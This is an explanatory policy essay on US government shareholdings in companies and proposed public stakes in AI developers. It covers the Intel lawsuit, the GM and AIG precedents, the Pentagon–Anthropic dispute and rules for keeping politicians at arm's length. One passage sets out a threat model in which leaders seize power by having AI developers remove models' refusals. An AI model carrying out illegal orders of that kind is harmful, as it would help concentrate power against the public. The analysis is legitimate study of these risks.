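Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is asking a court to cancel the government's stake in the company. Paisner (2026), in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, argues that no law lets the government take shares in a listed company, and that Intel got nothing of value in return because the government already owed it the money. He also accuses the directors of acting in their own interest, since the deal commits a tenth of the votes to whatever they recommend.

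The argument about legal authority seems stronger than the one about payment. By mid-2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion of its main grant and had requested another $850 million that it had already earned. Most of the remaining $4.8 billion depended on finishing factories, and Tan had just slowed construction in Ohio, so Intel gained something by getting that money early and with most of the obligations removed. Intel's lawyers also say the board negotiated and won better terms.

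Taylor-Kale (2026), in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, notes that Congress has authorised only a few bodies to own shares, such as the Development Finance Corporation and the Small Business Administration. The administration relies on broader laws, including the CHIPS Act, that earlier governments used for grants and loans. Taylor-Kale, a former Pentagon official, doesn't oppose public stakes in defence supply chains, but she wants Congress to say when they are justified and to outlaw conflicts of interest.

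The case moved to federal court in April (Bloomberg Law, *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court*, 2026), and a judge is due to hear it on 10 December. If Paisner wins on the question of authority, a deal in which Commerce simply accepted OpenAI's shares would also look doubtful, though a true gift raises different legal questions from a grant with conditions. If Paisner loses, the legality of the stake may remain undecided, because the judge could dismiss the case on the ground that Paisner should first have asked Intel's board to sue.

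### General Motors and AIG

The US has owned much larger stakes before, and it sold them. It acquired stakes in General Motors and the insurer AIG when it rescued them during the financial crisis. AIG's failure would have threatened banks around the world.

| | General Motors | AIG | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the stake | Bankruptcy | Near-bankruptcy | Support for US chipmaking |
| Largest public stake | About 60% | About 92% | 9.9% |
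| Public money | Nearly $50 billion | Up to $182 billion committed | $8.9 billion |
| Last public shares sold | December 2013 | December 2012 | Still held in October 2026 |
| Result | Loss of roughly $10 billion | Gain of about $23 billion | Paper gain of about $32 billion |

The AIG figures include Federal Reserve loans and other support as well as shares. The loss on General Motors leaves out what the government saved by preventing a collapse, such as unemployment benefits for car workers. So neither result is strong evidence about whether governments pick good investments.

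President Obama promised to keep out of General Motors' daily business, and his administration mostly did, but Congress was less restrained. In 2009 Representative Barney Frank, whose committee oversaw the rescue fund, persuaded the company to delay closing a parts warehouse in his Massachusetts district. After General Motors announced that it would drop more than a thousand dealers, Congress gave them a right to arbitration, and the company offered to take back hundreds. Members of Congress lobby private companies too, but it is hard for a company to refuse them when taxpayers own most of it.

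The economist Gary Hufbauer, discussing Intel in Quartz, warned that governments find it very hard to walk away from failed projects. The 2008 rescues partly counter this, since the Treasury left both companies within about five years, even though that meant selling General Motors shares at a loss. But officials treated those stakes as emergency measures from the start. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett has called the Intel stake "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", which implies that the government would keep it.

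The AIG rescue also produced the closest precedent for Paisner's case. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand AIG's shares but awarded the shareholders nothing, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. Two years later an appeals court threw out that ruling, saying the claim belonged to AIG itself, whose board had declined to sue. Paisner is suing on Intel's behalf and argues that asking its directors to sue would be pointless, since they approved the deal and are defendants.

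### What happens when politicians invest

In *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2013), the economists Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar studied 2,662 investments that 29 state funds made between 1984 and 2007. Funds with politicians involved in their management were much more likely to invest at home than funds that used outside managers. Funds with politicians involved also tended to buy into industries whose shares were already expensive compared with profits, and those valuations generally fell over the next year. Funds with outside managers bought into cheaper industries, whose valuations then rose.

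This doesn't prove that politicians made the funds invest badly. A government may put politicians in charge because it wants the fund to develop the local economy, and accept lower returns. But it suggests that if an American AI fund could choose its investments, politicians might be drawn to well-known American companies during a boom, when their shares cost most.

Serdar Dinç's *Politicians and Banks* (2005) compares government-owned and private banks in the 1990s and finds that in emerging markets the government-owned ones increased their lending in election years relative to the private ones. The extra lending was about 11% of a government-owned bank's loans, or roughly 0.5% of the typical country's GDP per election. Private banks in the same country faced the same economy, so a general boom before elections can't easily explain the difference.

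Politics can influence bank lending and public investment in rich democracies too. Florian Englmaier and Till Stowasser (2017) found that German savings banks, which local politicians help to oversee, lent more around local elections than comparable cooperative banks. In the US, Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura (2012) found that banks with political connections were more likely to receive money from the 2008 rescue fund, and that these investments did worse than those in unconnected banks. The Treasury mostly took non-voting shares in the banks it funded, but this did not prevent favouritism in choosing them.

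A government with half the votes at every developer could ask for election-year favours, such as a delay to layoffs or a new data centre in a swing state. If it held only a small non-voting stake, the obvious favour would be a bigger payment to citizens, as in Alaska's recent election years. The government could also put a president's name on the payments, as the Treasury did with Trump's on pandemic relief cheques in 2020.

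### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has announced no stake in Anthropic, yet it has put more pressure on Anthropic than on any company it partly owns, except perhaps Intel. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use emergency production powers against the company, then declared it a "supply-chain risk", a label that keeps a company out of defence work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

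Huddleston and DeHaven point out that the government could have cancelled its contract with Anthropic and bought from another company instead. In August a federal court in California ruled that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld another version, issued under a different law, by two votes to one. The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

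The government could do all this without owning any shares, so a small stake would add little to its power. A stake in Anthropic might even have discouraged the designation. A 5% stake would have been worth about $80 billion in early December, so an action that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost the public $8 billion. A government that owned shares only in OpenAI would have had the opposite incentive, because driving customers away from Anthropic could have made those shares more valuable.

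Holding half the votes would change much more. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits, and public directors could have pressed for that in the boardroom. If they had succeeded, Anthropic would not have been blacklisted and would have had no punishment to challenge in court. Other shareholders might have objected, but under Sanders's bill they couldn't have sued the public's directors. The public might never have learned of the disagreement.

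### Too many powers in one office

The federal government already regulates AI companies, buys from them and controls what they may export. If it also owned stakes in them, one president could use his power in any of these roles to get what he wanted in another. Some existing deals already combine roles. The Defense Department is the largest shareholder in the rare-earth miner MP Materials and has promised to buy all its magnets for ten years, according to CFR's *How the Government Invests*. Part of the government's option to buy shares in Trilogy Metals depends on construction of a road in Alaska that needs federal permits.

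Political use of a public stake is a more serious worry with AI companies than with magnet makers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders who want to seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and police to cooperate, and that advanced AI could do much of their work instead. People can refuse an illegal order, but an AI system would carry it out unless its developer had built it to refuse or had declined to sell it for that purpose. A president who controlled the developer could have the refusals removed and the sale approved.

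A milder precedent comes from Russia, where NTV, the main independent television channel, criticised the war in Chechnya. In 2001 Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, took NTV over through shares and unpaid debts and replaced its management, and many of the journalists left. The government presented the takeover as an ordinary business dispute.

American courts, newspapers and elections are much stronger than Russia's were. Private ownership also concentrates power, and no voter chose Musk or Anthropic's co-founders. Public directors might stop a founder who tried to use AI to gain political power. But it seems safer for founders and presidents to be able to block each other than for a president to control the developers as well as the army.

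The risk of political use depends mostly on whether the government can only block a company's actions or can also order them. A government couldn't use a golden share that blocks the release of a dangerous model to make a company build a surveillance system, but it might be able to with half the votes. Safety regulation can concentrate power too, since an agency that licenses models could threaten to withhold a licence from a company that criticised the president, unless the law limits its grounds for refusal, as Amodei proposes.

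### Rules that keep politicians at a distance

Governments have tried many ways to stop politicians from misusing state-owned shares. Each also reduces the public's influence over the company, which advocates of a large voting stake want to keep.

| Rule | What it should prevent | What the public gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Officials choosing directors or company policy | Any formal say, including over safety |
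| A cap on the stake | The government gaining control bit by bit | The votes to win a ballot alone, and some of the profit |
| Independent trustees | Ministers telling the fund how to vote | The ability to change the votes by changing the government |
| Arm's-length managers | Ministers choosing what to buy and sell | The use of investments to support jobs or regions |
| A regulator outside the owning ministry | Owners softening the rules for their own company | Easy sharing of information and experts |
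| Published votes | Secret bargains over votes | Some candour in private talks with companies |
| International standards | Poor practice in general | Very little |

Politicians can influence which shares a government fund buys even when the law bars the government from voting them. The US Thrift Savings Plan invests about $1 trillion of retirement savings for federal workers and soldiers, mostly in index funds. The law forbids the board that runs it, and every other federal agency, from voting the shares, so outside managers vote instead. That rule has held. But in 2020, when the board was about to move its international fund to an index that included Chinese companies, Trump administration officials objected and Trump moved to replace most of the board. The board postponed the change and later chose an index that left China out.

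Intel's case shows how such a promise can weaken in negotiation. Lutnick told CNBC before the deal that the government would hold non-voting shares. Instead, the government received voting shares and promised to vote with the board, except when its own interests are at stake. An AI deal would be safer if it created a separate class of non-voting shares that couldn't convert into voting shares while the government owned them.

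Caps work best when the government has no wish to invest at home. Norway's fund has kept within its 10% limit, but it buys only abroad. Canada's main public pension fund has long been limited to 30% of the votes for electing a company's directors. In 2024 the Canadian government proposed removing that limit for Canadian companies, to encourage the country's pension funds to invest more at home. An American AI fund would own shares almost entirely in American companies, so Congress would be tempted from the start to remove a cap. A cap of 5% would also rule out Sanders's plan.

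In January 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put a controlling stake of almost 80% in AIG into a trust and appointed three independent trustees to vote the shares for the taxpayer's benefit. The trustees helped to replace much of AIG's board. But when AIG paid $165 million in bonuses that March, the public held the government responsible, and the House of Representatives voted to tax the bonuses at 90%. The government could also influence AIG through its loans, which the trustees did not control. The trust kept officials from voting the shares until January 2011, when the shares passed to the Treasury, but it didn't convince the public that AIG was independent.

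Britain had similar trouble with arm's-length managers. After rescuing the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008, it set up a separate company, UK Financial Investments, to manage the shares commercially. Ministers still pressed the bank on bonuses and on lending to small businesses, and in 2013 a parliamentary commission said the arrangement merely disguised government control. Canada's pension fund has done better. Its managers must by law seek good returns, and changing that law requires the consent of two-thirds of the provinces, representing two-thirds of the population. US states have no such veto over Congress, so the managers of an AI fund would have weaker protection from political pressure.

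Putting the regulator and the shareholder in different ministries is especially hard in the US. The Commerce Department owns the Intel shares, controls exports of advanced chips and houses the government's centre for testing AI models. In June it also barred foreigners from using Anthropic's best models. Giving it OpenAI's shares as well would make the same department both owner and regulator. The Treasury or a new fund would be a better owner, but every department still answers to the president. A February 2025 executive order extended White House supervision to agencies that Congress had designed to be independent. An American AI regulator would need the kind of legal independence that France gives its nuclear regulator, and it isn't clear that the courts would allow it.

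If the government published its shareholder votes, as Norway's fund does, the public would see its influence only on decisions put to a vote. The public learned about the calls to Apple and the warning to Intel's board from journalists and a lawsuit. A stricter rule would make officials publish their contacts with any company in which the government owns a stake, and with businesses they encourage to buy from that company. Companies might then be less frank with officials about security problems, so the rule would need an exception for safety information. An inspector general would check that officials didn't abuse the exception.

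International standards already recommend most of these safeguards. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, advises governments to separate owning companies from regulating them, to coordinate ownership through one body and to leave management to the board. The US government does not follow that advice. Four agencies make its deals, and *The Shareholder State* (Crebo-Rediker, 2026) describes its minerals stakes as "a portfolio without a manager". However, the OECD guidelines mainly concern companies that a state controls.

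The Santiago Principles, which a group of sovereign wealth funds drew up in 2008 with help from the International Monetary Fund, say that a fund should invest for financial reasons or publish its other aims, so they would allow an AI fund to pursue safety openly. But the principles are voluntary, and funds largely assess their own compliance. The principles had no power over 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund whose advisory board the prime minister chaired. US prosecutors say officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion from it. Congress could write the principles into an American fund's founding law, which would at least let a court enforce them.
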